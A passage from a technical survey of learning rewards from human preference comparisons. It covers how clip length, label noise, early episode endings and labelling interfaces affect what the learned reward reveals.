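Longer clips solve this task, but a slightly longer route brings the problem back. For clips of $L$ steps, let the longer route take $L + 1$ ordinary steps. The route is then the better choice if a step costs less than $2/(L+1)$, while the labels stay the same for any cost below $2/L$. With 25-step clips, for example, costs of 0.070 and 0.079 per step produce identical labels. At the lower cost the 26-step route loses 1.82 points and is worth taking, and at the higher cost it loses 2.05 and is not. (The condition that the paper prints for the second cost seems to be a slip.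 With one-step clips it would require a cost of more than 3, which the labels would reveal.)

The example is less troubling with longer clips. Suppose the program picks at random among the step costs that fit the labels. If the longer route is best, the program will wrongly stop half the time with one-step clips but only one time in 26 with 25-step clips. If stopping is best, it will usually take the longer route instead, but with 25-step clips that mistake loses less than 0.08 points.

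If a labeller judges by regret, even one-step clips can reveal the optimal policy, because the labeller has already considered what happens after the clip. When each step carries a penalty of 0.5, stopping has a regret of 1 and the first step of the longer route has a regret of 0. When the penalty is 1.5, these values swap. The general proof uses the same fact. The best actions have zero regret and no action can have less, so the top-ranked segments contain only best actions, and the program can identify the optimal policies from them. But the proof assumes that labels follow regret exactly, and the people in the delivery study followed it only in part.

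### What noisy labels add

Labellers' mistakes can help identify the reward because, under the logistic formula, labellers pick the worse clip more often when the two clips are closer in reward. The share of wrong answers therefore shows the size of the difference. In the one-step comparison above, if the penalty per step is 0.5, the ordinary step leads by 1.5 points and a noisy labeller picks it 82% of the time. If the penalty is 1.5, it leads by only 0.5 points and the labeller picks it 62% of the time. With enough repeated answers, the program can distinguish these two reward functions.

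Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely on this. The noise is meant to represent human error, and nothing guarantees that people err in the proportions the formula requires. Measuring those proportions also requires repeated answers about the same pair. The delivery study collected about 1.5 answers per pair, so its program could only estimate error rates by pooling answers about different pairs.

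For some tasks, changing the clip length doesn't reveal more about the reward. One example is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and otherwise wins a prize, with no further reward after either. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A labeller who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, and longer clips would only add steps worth nothing. A labeller who judges by regret prefers the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

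The team tested this in simulation on small grids where some cells gave random rewards. They used four sets of reward values, with ten grids for each set and 3,000 labelled pairs of three-step clips per grid. Learning with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on every grid. With noiseless labels, the partial-return model succeeded on every grid for two sets of reward values and on none for the other two. Adding noise to the labels fixed one of the two failures. The noise could reveal little about the reward, because the values were as large as 1,000 points and a labeller who follows the logistic formula gets a 10-point difference wrong only about once in 22,000 answers.

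### A constant added to every reward

Noise shows the gap between two rewards but not their actual values. Rewards of −0.5 for an ordinary step and −2 for stopping have the same gap as rewards of −2.5 and −4. The longer route is best under the first pair, but stopping is better under the second because it loses 4 points while the longer route loses 5.

If both clips in a pair have the same number of real steps, a constant added to the reward for every step cancels out of the comparison, as it does for clips from a single stage. This happens at any segment length, so neither more labels nor longer clips will reveal the constant.

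If every episode also has the same number of steps, the constant is harmless because it changes the total reward of every possible run by the same amount. If episodes can end early, the constant can reverse the best behaviour. For example, an agent that loses 1 point per step until it leaves a maze should hurry to the exit. Adding 2 to every reward means it gains 1 point per step, so it should never leave. The regret model is sensitive to this change, because any constant that alters the best behaviour also alters which actions have zero regret.

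In the delivery study, this ambiguity probably explains why the partial-return model failed on the first round of human answers. The second round had added two kinds of pairs. To find out which one mattered, the team took the full set of answers and removed only the pairs in which a clip ended early. The partial-return model fell back to −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model stayed at 0.999. So the lack of early-ending clips was enough to cause the failure.

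The team made many of those clips by taking a clip in which the van's episode ended on the third move, cutting off the first move, and adding a blank step at the end. If the van reaches its destination over white road, the original clip is worth −1 − 1 + 50 = 48 and the shortened one −1 + 50 + 0 = 49. Suppose the program's reward for every move is too high by $k$. The clips are then worth $48 + 3k$ and $49 + 2k$, so the shortened one is worth $1 - k$ more. If people prefer the shortened clip, $k$ must be below 1, which means the program's reward for an ordinary move, $-1 + k$, must still be negative.

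In simulations on 100 random grids, removing early-ending clips again hurt the partial-return model but made no visible difference to the regret model.

#### What happens after the end

The remedy works because the blank steps fix one reward at zero, which gives every other reward a definite level. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this adds an assumption that isn't in the labels. Labellers may not value the time after an episode at zero. For instance, if a delivery van can start another paid job as soon as it arrives, finishing early is worth more than the blank steps imply.

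Other systems set the reward level differently, for example by normalising the learned rewards or penalising large ones. Each choice also affects whether the agent will hurry or linger, and Knox and colleagues complain that papers rarely discuss this. They suggest that the ambiguity in the level may partly explain why so many experiments force all episodes to the same length.

The documentation of *imitation*, a code library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, recommends episodes of equal length because early endings reveal the task. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings for the same reason. In CartPole, a standard test where the episode ends when a pole falls over, an agent that earns any positive reward per step will learn to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, where the episode ends at the top of a hill, an agent that earns any negative reward per step will learn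 to drive there. In both tasks, the learned reward only needs the right sign, which comparisons of equal-length clips from the middle of an episode can't determine. A method whose rewards happen to have that sign will appear to have learned the task from its labels. By default, the library blocks training of preference-based methods on tasks like these.

#### One-step clips and later rewards

One-step clips also can't show how much the labeller discounts future reward. Many reinforcement learning tasks use a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. A reward of 2 after three steps is worth 1.46 now if $\gamma = 0.9$, which is more than an immediate reward of 1, but only 0.69 if $\gamma = 0.7$. A one-step clip contains no delayed reward, so a labeller who judges by partial return gives the same answer whatever the discount. In two-step clips,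 a preference for getting the same reward on the first step rather than the second would reveal the discounting.

Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications of learning from preferences, which fine-tune language models, use segments of length one. If the system treats each answer as a complete episode, no later reward follows, so the discount makes no difference. The discount would matter in a task that continued over several answers.

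### Fragments against whole trajectories

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, the paper's term for segments, determine the reward for every possible step exactly. This theorem also assumes unlimited labels based on partial return. It doesn't contradict the results above, because its fragments can have any length, including zero, and the labeller can compare fragments of different lengths.

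The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which is worth nothing. If $P$ is the probability that the labeller prefers the step, its reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the labeller answers. With $\beta = 1$, a labeller who prefers the step 38% of the time reveals a reward of about −0.5.

A labeller can't watch an empty clip, but comparing a two-step clip with its own first step would give the same information. The two differ only by the reward for the second step, discounted if the task has a discount. The shortened delivery clips use a similar idea. This comparison is impossible when all clips have the same number of real steps. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of minimum and maximum lengths to future work, so their theorem doesn't cover what a labeller can reveal with only 25-step clips, for example.

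Comparing whole trajectories reveals less about the reward. Even with noisy labels, it leaves room for what the paper calls potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the rewards to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Suppose there is no discount and $\Phi$ is 5 when a robot's gripper is next to a plate and 0 everywhere else. The robot then gains 5 points for reaching the plate and loses 5 for leaving it. Over a complete run that starts and ends away from the plate, these extra points cancel, so comparing such runs cannot reveal the change. A clip that stops at the plate includes the gain without the loss, so fragments reveal the change.

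Shaping of this kind never changes which behaviour is best, so whole trajectories still determine the optimal policies if the labels have the assumed noise, even though they leave more of the reward function undetermined than fragments do. They can't determine the rewards in situations that no run from the usual starting states can reach, but the agent won't need those rewards unless someone moves it to an environment where those situations occur.

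Regret fits the same formula. In a deterministic task without discounting, the negative of a step's regret is its reward plus the change in state value, which is the true reward shaped with $\Phi = V$. So if labellers compare segments by regret and a program treats their answers as comparisons of partial return, it can learn a shaped version of the true reward. The best behaviour then stays the same as long as the program also gets the constant right. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, each preference model learned best from labels it had generated. Using the partial-return model on regret labels did less harm than using the regret model on partial-return labels.

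Without noise, whole trajectories still solve the first problem in this section, because the labeller can compare stopping directly with the full longer route. They don't solve the gamble, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a prize makes up for the risk of a loss. Skalse and colleagues show that solving it would require the labeller to choose between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with stated odds. Such choices determine the reward except for its scale, any shaping, and its values in unreachable situations.

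How much noiseless fragment comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has two actions, worth 1 and $1 + \gamma$. The labeller finds one step of the better action exactly as good as two steps of the other, and this tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. The tie again depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. In another example, only one action ever earns anything, and the labels reveal only that its reward is positive, not how large it is.

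### Lengths from 1 to 20 steps in simulation

All these results assume unlimited labels and allow for the worst possible task. On ordinary tasks, the partial-return model often does well. Knox and colleagues generated 100 variants of the delivery grid and had each model learn from labels it had produced itself, using three-step clips that included early endings. With 30 labels, the partial-return model led to near-optimal behaviour on 73 grids and the regret model on 83. With 3,000 labels, the numbers were 91 and 96.

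The team then varied the segment length between 1 and 20 steps, with datasets of 3 to 3,000 labelled pairs. The number of environments is given as 30 in the text but 100 in two of the captions. A program created each clip by choosing a random starting cell and random moves. For each dataset size, the team measured the rank correlation between segment length and how often learning produced near-optimal behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in length helped. The table shows the average correlation over the seven dataset sizes.

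| Model that labelled and learned | Labels | Correlation between length and success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Noiseless | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | Noisy | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | Noiseless | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Noisy | 0.47 | 0.016 |

A rank correlation doesn't show how much the longer clips helped. From the plots, the team judges the gain to be large for partial return with noiseless labels, smaller but visible for partial return with noisy labels, and minor for regret with noisy labels. The p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. With seven dataset sizes, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.016, which means the correlation was positive at every size. The seven results also aren't independent, because they come from the same environments.

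Consistent with the theory, partial return gained most from longer clips when the labels had no noise, which is when short clips reveal the least about the reward. With 20-step clips and noiseless labels, the two models did about equally well, and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead. A longer clip shows more of an action's consequences, so the labeller has less need to consider what happens after the clip ends.

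Early endings may account for part of the gain. A one-step clip can't end before its last step, so a dataset of these clips has no blank steps and can't determine the level of the rewards. A van making 20 random moves has far more chances to run into a sheep or reach its destination. The simulation doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of seeing more consequences. Adding a few early-ending clips to a set of short ones might give much of the same improvement.

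The test also made it easy to learn from long clips. Knox and colleagues expected length to make credit assignment harder, but they gave their program the grid features that could affect the reward, such as coins and roadblocks, so it only had to find a weight for each. The delivery task had six such features. Credit assignment on a 20-step clip could be much harder for a neural network that has to learn from raw images.

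The number of queries was the same at every clip length, as in the 2017 single-step test, so datasets with longer clips also contained more footage. In the largest datasets, 3,000 pairs of one-step clips contained 6,000 steps, while 3,000 pairs of 20-step clips contained up to 120,000.

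## The best segment length for a fixed viewing budget

Experiments that fix the number of queries favour longer segments, because longer segments put more footage in each query. Assmus and colleagues instead fixed the total footage labellers watch at $N$ steps, which is enough to compare $N/(2L)$ pairs of $L$-step segments. The team derived a bound on the error for each length and tested in simulation whether the best length rises with the budget.

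### A labeller who looks ahead

The theory assumes that a labeller judges the rewards in a segment plus a rough forecast of what the agent will earn afterwards. This perceived return is

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\left[\,Q(s_L, a_L) + \xi\,\right]$$

As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $Q(s_L, a_L)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from the last step of the segment onwards if it keeps its current policy. The labeller can only estimate this number, and $\xi$ is the error in that estimate, which lies between $-\nu$ and $\nu$. The probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 is the logistic function of $G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2)$.

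Unlike the regret model, this model only requires labellers to guess how the agent in the segment will continue. The formula doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a segment that begins near the goal has an advantage. People in the delivery study partly corrected for this.

A head start does less damage here than in a method that fits a reward function. SP3O, the team's method, makes the actions in a segment more likely if its perceived return is higher than the other segment's, and less likely otherwise. An action can't change where its segment began, so over many pairs the head starts cancel out and only add noise. The team proves that, if the forecasts are accurate and the recordings come from the current policy, these updates on average point in the same direction as updates based on the whole task, whatever the segment length.

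SP3O also needs an estimate of how much better one segment is, which a single choice can't provide. The program therefore collects many answers about each pair and inverts the logistic formula to calculate the difference. If 36 of 50 answers favour segment 1, the estimated difference is $\log(0.72/0.28) = 0.94$.

### The error bound

Suppose a program estimates how good a policy is by averaging the perceived returns of its segments. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error is no larger than

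$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps of footage, $L$ is the segment length, $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a larger error, and $\nu$ is the largest possible forecasting error. The logarithm is natural. An agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so it can earn at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total.

The first term grows with segment length, because longer segments leave the program with fewer to average. The second term shrinks, because a forecast made at the end of a longer segment concerns a more distant future, which $\gamma$ discounts more heavily. Extra footage reduces only the first term, because the proof allows for every forecast being wrong in the same direction.

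When $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 5$, the agent can earn at most 20, and a forecast can be off by a quarter of that.

| Segment length | Pairs in 10,000 steps | First term, 10,000 steps | Second term | Bound, 10,000 steps | Bound, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 200 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 43 | 116 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
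| 80 | 62 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 11.0 |

With 10,000 steps, the bound is lowest at a length of 43, although every length from 30 to 60 comes within 0.14 of the minimum. With 1,000 steps, single steps are best. The best length stays at 1 until the budget passes roughly 1,800 steps, then jumps to about 19.

The result is just as sensitive to the labeller's forecasting. With 10,000 steps, the best length is 1 if $\nu$ is 1 and about 60 if $\nu$ is 10. The paper doesn't estimate $\nu$ for real people, so designers can't yet use the formula to choose a clip length.

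These numbers are upper limits, not measured errors. The first term allows perceived returns to vary over the whole range from 0 to 20, but a half-trained agent's may differ by only a few points. The best length is then longer than the formula gives. The second term assumes that every forecast is wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. If forecasting errors partly cancel, the best length is shorter.

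The proof also averages perceived returns as if the program could read them directly, although it has to infer them from choices. The bound leaves out credit assignment because it concerns the value of a policy, not which actions to change. Long segments have a further disadvantage here, since SP3O uses one estimated difference to adjust all the actions in a segment, whether there are 5 or 43.

### The running robot

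The team tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried eight lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six footage budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose with the budget, as the bound predicts. The team used only 100 seeds in its main comparison with other methods, so the differences between lengths were probably small compared with the random variation between runs.

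The bound may not be the right explanation for this result, though, because of how the simulated labeller made its forecasts. It used the reward that the agent actually went on to collect in the rest of the recording. Adding this to the reward inside the segment gives the total from the segment's first step to the end of the recording, wherever the segment stops. A 5-step segment and a 40-step segment that start at the same moment therefore get the same score. (If one segment starts closer to the end of its recording than the other, the labeller looks equally far ahead in both, but the segment length still makes no difference.)

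Longer segments therefore didn't give this labeller a better view. Its forecasting errors were mostly random and average out over many recordings, whereas the second term of the bound describes errors that persist. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer longer segments for a labeller like this, at any budget. The rise in the best length probably has another cause, perhaps the way SP3O spreads each answer over the actions in a segment. The team's other tests changed the learning rule but not the labeller, so they don't settle the question.

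The experiments also used far more labels than people could supply. The main experiment allowed 90,000 steps of footage at each of 100 policy updates, equivalent to 45 pairs of whole episodes. The smallest budget in the length test was a sixteenth of that, enough for 70 pairs of 40-step segments per update. The program collected 50 answers about each pair, though the budget counts them as one viewing. Even at the smallest budget, this comes to 350,000 answers over the whole run, or about 390 hours of work at four seconds each. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI labellers.

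In the main comparison, SP3O used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, and three other methods compared whole trajectories. All the methods learned from simulated labels. On the longest episodes, at least one of the three SP3O versions beat every whole-trajectory method in all three robot tasks. Choosing the best of three lengths afterwards gives SP3O an advantage, but the trend with episode length also favours segments. On a swimming robot, SP3O improved as episodes got longer, while all three whole-trajectory methods got worse. On a four-legged robot, one of those methods improved as well.

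### Sentences against whole continuations

The same team trained GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, to write less toxic text. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. Two rival methods, Online DPO and P3O, compared the two continuations of each prompt, which gave eight pairs. SP3O cut the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, including sentences from different prompts. An evaluator would have read about the same amount of text either way.

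The labeller was Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. A pair entered the training data only if its two scores differed by at least 0.05.

With continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. At limits of 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity in fewer training steps than the other two methods. For a given drop in toxicity, each method still moved the model about as far from its original behaviour as it had at 64 tokens, so sentence-length segments made training faster but didn't improve this trade-off.

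SP3O gets more pairs from longer continuations because they contain more text, while the rival methods still get eight. If a sentence has 20 tokens, sixteen continuations of 256 tokens yield about 100 pairs. This illustrates the advantage of many short comparisons over a few long ones, but the task suits short segments unusually well. A labeller can usually recognise an insult from its own sentence, with hardly any need to forecast. A sentence that sets up a misleading conclusion three sentences later would be much harder to judge alone.

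### Tests that fix the number of queries

Earlier experiments seemed to favour longer segments more generally. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) varied the segment length for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. Averaged over ten runs, longer segments gave better results than single steps, and the paper suggests that this is because they provide more context for learning the reward. The labeller was a program that applied the true reward, so it needed no context to answer correctly, and any benefit must have come from what the learner could do with the labels.

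Lee and colleagues measure feedback by the number of queries throughout and don't describe any adjustment for the amount of footage. They don't give the number of queries for this test, but another test on the same robot used 1,400. That many queries would contain 140,000 steps in total with their usual 50-step segments, but only 2,800 with single-step segments.

In the fixed-query test in *LEMUR*, agents trained on the shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. *LEMUR* concludes that how much behaviour a query covers matters much more than which segments the program selects. As in the simulation by Knox and colleagues, the extra footage may explain the gain.

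These results don't contradict the bound. If the number of pairs is fixed at $n$, the footage is $N = 2Ln$, and the first term becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Only the second term still depends on segment length, and it always falls as segments get longer. Under the same formula, the best length can therefore be 1 step when footage is scarce and the longest possible when queries are scarce.

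*PEBBLE* also includes experiments with human labellers, in which the team taught robots new movements from one-second clips. One robot learned to do a backflip from 50 answers, and another learned to wave a leg from 200. Each experiment took at most an hour of human time. The team didn't try other clip lengths with human labellers.

### Cutting the same episode into more pieces

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) also keep the footage constant, but their labeller rates every segment separately instead of comparing two. They cut each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. The labeller watches the whole episode whatever $m$ is, so a larger $m$ gives more ratings of the same footage. The researchers measure how much reward the agent loses while it learns, compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the first episode.

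#### Thumbs up or thumbs down

In the binary version, the labeller gives each segment a thumbs up with a probability equal to the logistic function of its total reward. The team's limit on the agent's losses contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. For episodes of 100 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the factor is 3.5 with 20 segments, 12 with ten and 148 with five. If the labeller rates the whole episode at once, it is about 72 billion. Du and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size.

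This is because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large totals. Suppose one way of driving earns 0.5 per step and another earns 0.4. Over five steps the totals are 2.5 and 2, which get a thumbs up 92% and 88% of the time, so repeated ratings reveal the difference. Over 50 steps the totals are 25 and 20. Even the worse drive gets a thumbs down only about once in 485 million ratings, so the program learns practically nothing about which drive is better.

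This doesn't carry over directly to comparison queries. The same labeller would pick the better of the two 50-step drives 99.3% of the time, because only the 5-point difference between them matters. The worst case in the proof depends on good and slightly worse behaviour both earning large totals, and most of those totals cancel in a comparison. Long comparisons become uninformative in this way only if the totals are far apart.

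The best length also depends on whether labellers respond to total or average reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a method that averages over the steps of a segment, so length itself doesn't affect the predicted preference. Assmus and colleagues scaled their simulated labeller for the methods that compared whole trajectories, so that a given gap in average reward produced the same probability at every episode length. If people judge average quality, longer clips don't push their answers towards certainty, and the exponential penalty disappears.

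#### Reporting the sum

In the second version, the labeller reports the total reward of each segment as a number, with some random error for every step. Du and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable losses then don't depend on the number of segments, apart from logarithmic factors. If the error per step has a standard deviation of 1, a single total for 100 steps has an error of about 10. Ten totals, each covering ten steps, have errors of about 3.2 each, but their sum again has an error of about 10. The agent is trying to maximise the total for the episode, so the finer numbers help it little.

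The team's simulations agreed with both results. They used 100-step episodes with between 1 and 100 segments and repeated each setting 20 times. Losses fell rapidly with binary ratings as the number of segments rose, but stayed almost the same with sums, falling slightly when the segments were very short.

#### Larger tasks and unequal cuts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the theory to tasks with too many states to list one by one and find the same contrast between ratings and sums. Their lower limit for binary ratings is proportional to

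$$\sqrt{m}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

Because of the square root, shortening the segments eventually stops helping. This expression is smallest when a segment can earn at most about 1 point, or two steps if each step can earn 0.5. With even shorter segments, each rating is just as noisy but the difference being rated is smaller.

The program was also allowed to choose where to cut after seeing the episode. Equal segments gave the lowest upper bound on losses, because one long segment can outweigh several short ones. For a 24-step episode with $r_{\max} = 0.5$, using segments of 3, 3, 3 and 15 steps instead of four 6-step segments multiplies the part of the bound that depends on the curve's flatness by about 4.5. Equal cuts also gave the smallest losses in simulations with four and six segments.

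Liu and colleagues leave open whether a cleverer algorithm could benefit from unequal cuts. Unequal cuts may also help human labellers, which the theory doesn't consider. Du and colleagues mention rating a car as it crosses an intersection or parks, and these manoeuvres take different amounts of time. Cutting a trajectory into equal segments can split a parking manoeuvre in the middle, leaving the labeller to judge half of it.

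### From footage to working time

The SP3O bound counts only footage toward the budget. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the best plan under the bound in the example above is 500 comparisons of single frames. Played side by side at 15 steps per second, they would take 33 seconds to watch. No person could make 500 comparisons in that time, since the contractors in the 2017 study needed 3 to 5 seconds for each one.

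Suppose again that each comparison takes three seconds on top of the time spent watching the footage. The 500 single-frame comparisons then take about 26 minutes. In the same time, a labeller could compare 261 pairs of 43-step clips, with each clip lasting 2.9 seconds. The bound is then 6.2 for the single frames and 2.3 for the 43-step clips. The best length for 26 minutes of work is about 68 steps, or 4.5 seconds.

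The three-second overhead is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the overhead is only one second and the budget is the time 500 single-frame comparisons would then take, the best length is still about 52 steps. The recommendation to use single steps comes from ignoring the overhead of each new clip.

At 15 steps per second and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, an event three seconds after the start of a clip counts for only a tenth of its value. A person who sees that a robot is about to fall is unlikely to discount the fall so steeply. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same reduction takes about 15 seconds, so a labeller's poor forecasts would still matter in much longer clips.

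The bound also keeps $\nu$ the same at every length, but forecasts based on a single frame, which can't show speed, should be worse than forecasts based on three seconds of video. This favours longer clips than the formula suggests. The formula also doesn't account for labellers who forget the first half of a clip, which would favour shorter clips, or who answer the 500th query less carefully than the first.

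## Long recordings and the labeller's workload

To find out what makes long recordings hard to compare, researchers have to watch people label them. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, did this with videos of a robot arm that picks up a can from a crowded table and puts it in a bin. They then built a labelling system around the problems they found. Their labellers watched whole episodes of up to eight seconds, about five times as long as the robot clips of 2017. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compare whole episodes, but for modelling reasons and with a program as the labeller.)

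### What twelve people missed

The team first asked 12 people, most of whom knew little about robotics, to compare 36 pairs each on a plain interface modelled on the one from 2017. The comparisons took each person 15.4 minutes on average, or 26 seconds per pair. Each person then watched a recording of their screen and explained their choices.

People began without a standard to judge by. One participant treated knocking a can over as a serious fault because he expected the robot would then be unable to grab it. Later he saw the robot push a can down and pick it up anyway, and he changed how much weight he gave to collisions. His early and late answers followed different rules, but fitting one reward function to all of them means treating his preferences as constant. Others couldn't say whether a path was long because they didn't know how long the robot's paths usually were.

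People also missed details, and one didn't notice a small collision between the can and the table. At 20 frames per second, an eight-second video has 160 frames, and a collision may take up only a few of them. Other features, such as the force of a contact, don't show up on video.

Three participants said they felt bored or mentally exhausted, and one called the task "incredibly tedious". Many participants kept asking how many pairs were left, although the session lasted only about 15 minutes. The paper suggests that fatigue makes labels worse, but this first study recorded only how people felt, not whether their later answers were less reliable.

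### What the interface adds

FARPLS keeps the two side-by-side videos but changes how pairs are chosen. To help labellers form criteria, the program groups the recordings by safety, efficiency and quality of movement, and starts with pairs from groups the labeller hasn't seen yet, so labellers see the range of the robot's behaviour before making fine distinctions. After that, it prioritises pairs that few people have labelled. The choice also depends on how similar the two recordings are, how much labellers disagree about them and how familiar the labeller is with that kind of pair.

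Buttons below the videos mark important moments: each collision, the pick-up, the release, the can's highest point and its closest approach to the edge of the table. Hovering over a button displays a still image from the camera angle that shows the moment best. Clicking it loops a short stretch of video, for both recordings if both contain the event. The buttons are meant for people who overlook details, and they offer some of the benefits of a short clip without cutting the recording, because a labeller can study a collision closely and still see what led to it and what followed.

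A chart for each recording shows the feature on which that recording differs most from the average. The labeller can see from the chart whether a path is unusually long, and it can include quantities the camera doesn't show, such as contact force and estimated power use. Christiano and colleagues had removed torques from the reward because labellers couldn't see them.

To keep labellers attentive, the program repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 pairs and then after every 10. It praises labellers who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who change it. A progress bar counts ten stages instead of single pairs, because the team thought the full number might overwhelm people.

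### Better consistency, longer sessions

The team then split 42 new participants at random between FARPLS and a plain interface with only the videos and the progress bar. Each person compared 105 pairs drawn from 30 recordings and repeated 10 of those comparisons. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
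| Labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | 0.002 |
| How mentally challenging | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in the labels | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
| Easy to establish criteria | 4.7 | 5.6 | 0.02 |
| Boring | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.04 |

The p-values below 0.05 come from one-sided tests. On a two-sided test, the difference in boredom would not be significant (p ≈ 0.08).

The study measured label quality only by consistency. If people choose between two answers and are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, agreeing with themselves 79% of the time implies mistakes on about 12% of answers, and 89% implies about 6%. Under the same assumptions, an answer given with FARPLS carries up to 43% more information. But it takes 39% longer, at 16 seconds instead of 12, so the two interfaces yield nearly the same information per minute.

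That calculation covers only random errors. A labeller can also be consistently wrong, for example by always ignoring how the robot holds the can. Lyu and colleagues had no true reward to check the answers against, and they say they had too little data to train and test a reward model. About five people in each group answered each pair, so the team could also have measured how often labellers agreed.

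The experiment also does not show which part of FARPLS helped. Only one group received messages about their consistency, and that group also saw the pairs in a different order, starting with deliberately dissimilar ones. These may have been easier to answer the same way twice. Users rated this ordering the most helpful part of the system, at 6.2 out of 7. The buttons and charts scored 5.6 and 5.9 on two questions, and the messages scored just over 5.

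In interviews, 18 of the 21 people with the plain interface said they had not considered power use, 14 had not considered contact force and 7 had not considered speed. None had ignored collisions. Yet both groups gave almost the same rating, about 4 out of 7, when asked whether they might be overlooking important details. Lyu and colleagues see this as overconfidence. That seems fair for speed, but not for contact force, which wasn't shown on the screen.

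Both groups also got faster during the session. The team attributes this to growing familiarity, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a source of more accurate answers. But people also speed up when they stop paying attention, and a single consistency score for the whole session isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

### Comparing whole groups of clips

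Whereas Lyu and colleagues made each comparison more thorough, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get more preferences from each one. Their interface arranges all the videos from a round of training in a ring, with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups, removes any videos that don't fit and decides which group is better. The program turns this decision into one pair for each video in the larger group, so comparing a group of eight with a group of five produces eight preferences.

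Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairs on the one-legged Hopper robot. They used each for seven three-minute rounds, and the robot trained for about two minutes between rounds. They followed the 2017 priorities, which put movement to the right first and height second.

On average, the group interface produced 87% more preferences in the same time. Of those preferences, 10.8% contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. Robots trained with the group interface also scored higher, averaging 1,043 against 648, and were better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. If the interfaces were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would happen about a third of the time.

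Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful but harder to use. One participant trained the study's best robot with it but still found comparing ordinary pairs quicker and less mentally demanding.

The number of preferences exaggerates the gain, because eight preferences from one verdict are not separate judgements. If the user misjudges the groups, most of the eight may be wrong together. The team's simulations suggest that each of these preferences can be worth less than one from comparing a pair. When every method had the same number of preferences, a simulated labeller that compared groups suggested by the program did worse than one that compared pairs (p = 0.04). A second simulated labeller, which chose groups ranging from very bad to very good behaviour, did slightly better than the one that compared pairs, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08).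 It chose groups by their true rewards, which a person has to estimate by looking.

### Fifty steps or two hundred

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used 200-step Hopper clips instead of 50-step ones because people couldn't judge the shorter clips. Researchers rarely choose longer clips for this reason. The team did not publish a comparison of the two lengths. A step lasts 0.008 seconds in the standard version of Hopper, so at normal speed 50 steps take 0.4 seconds and 200 take 1.6 seconds. The longer length is close to what Christiano and colleagues chose.

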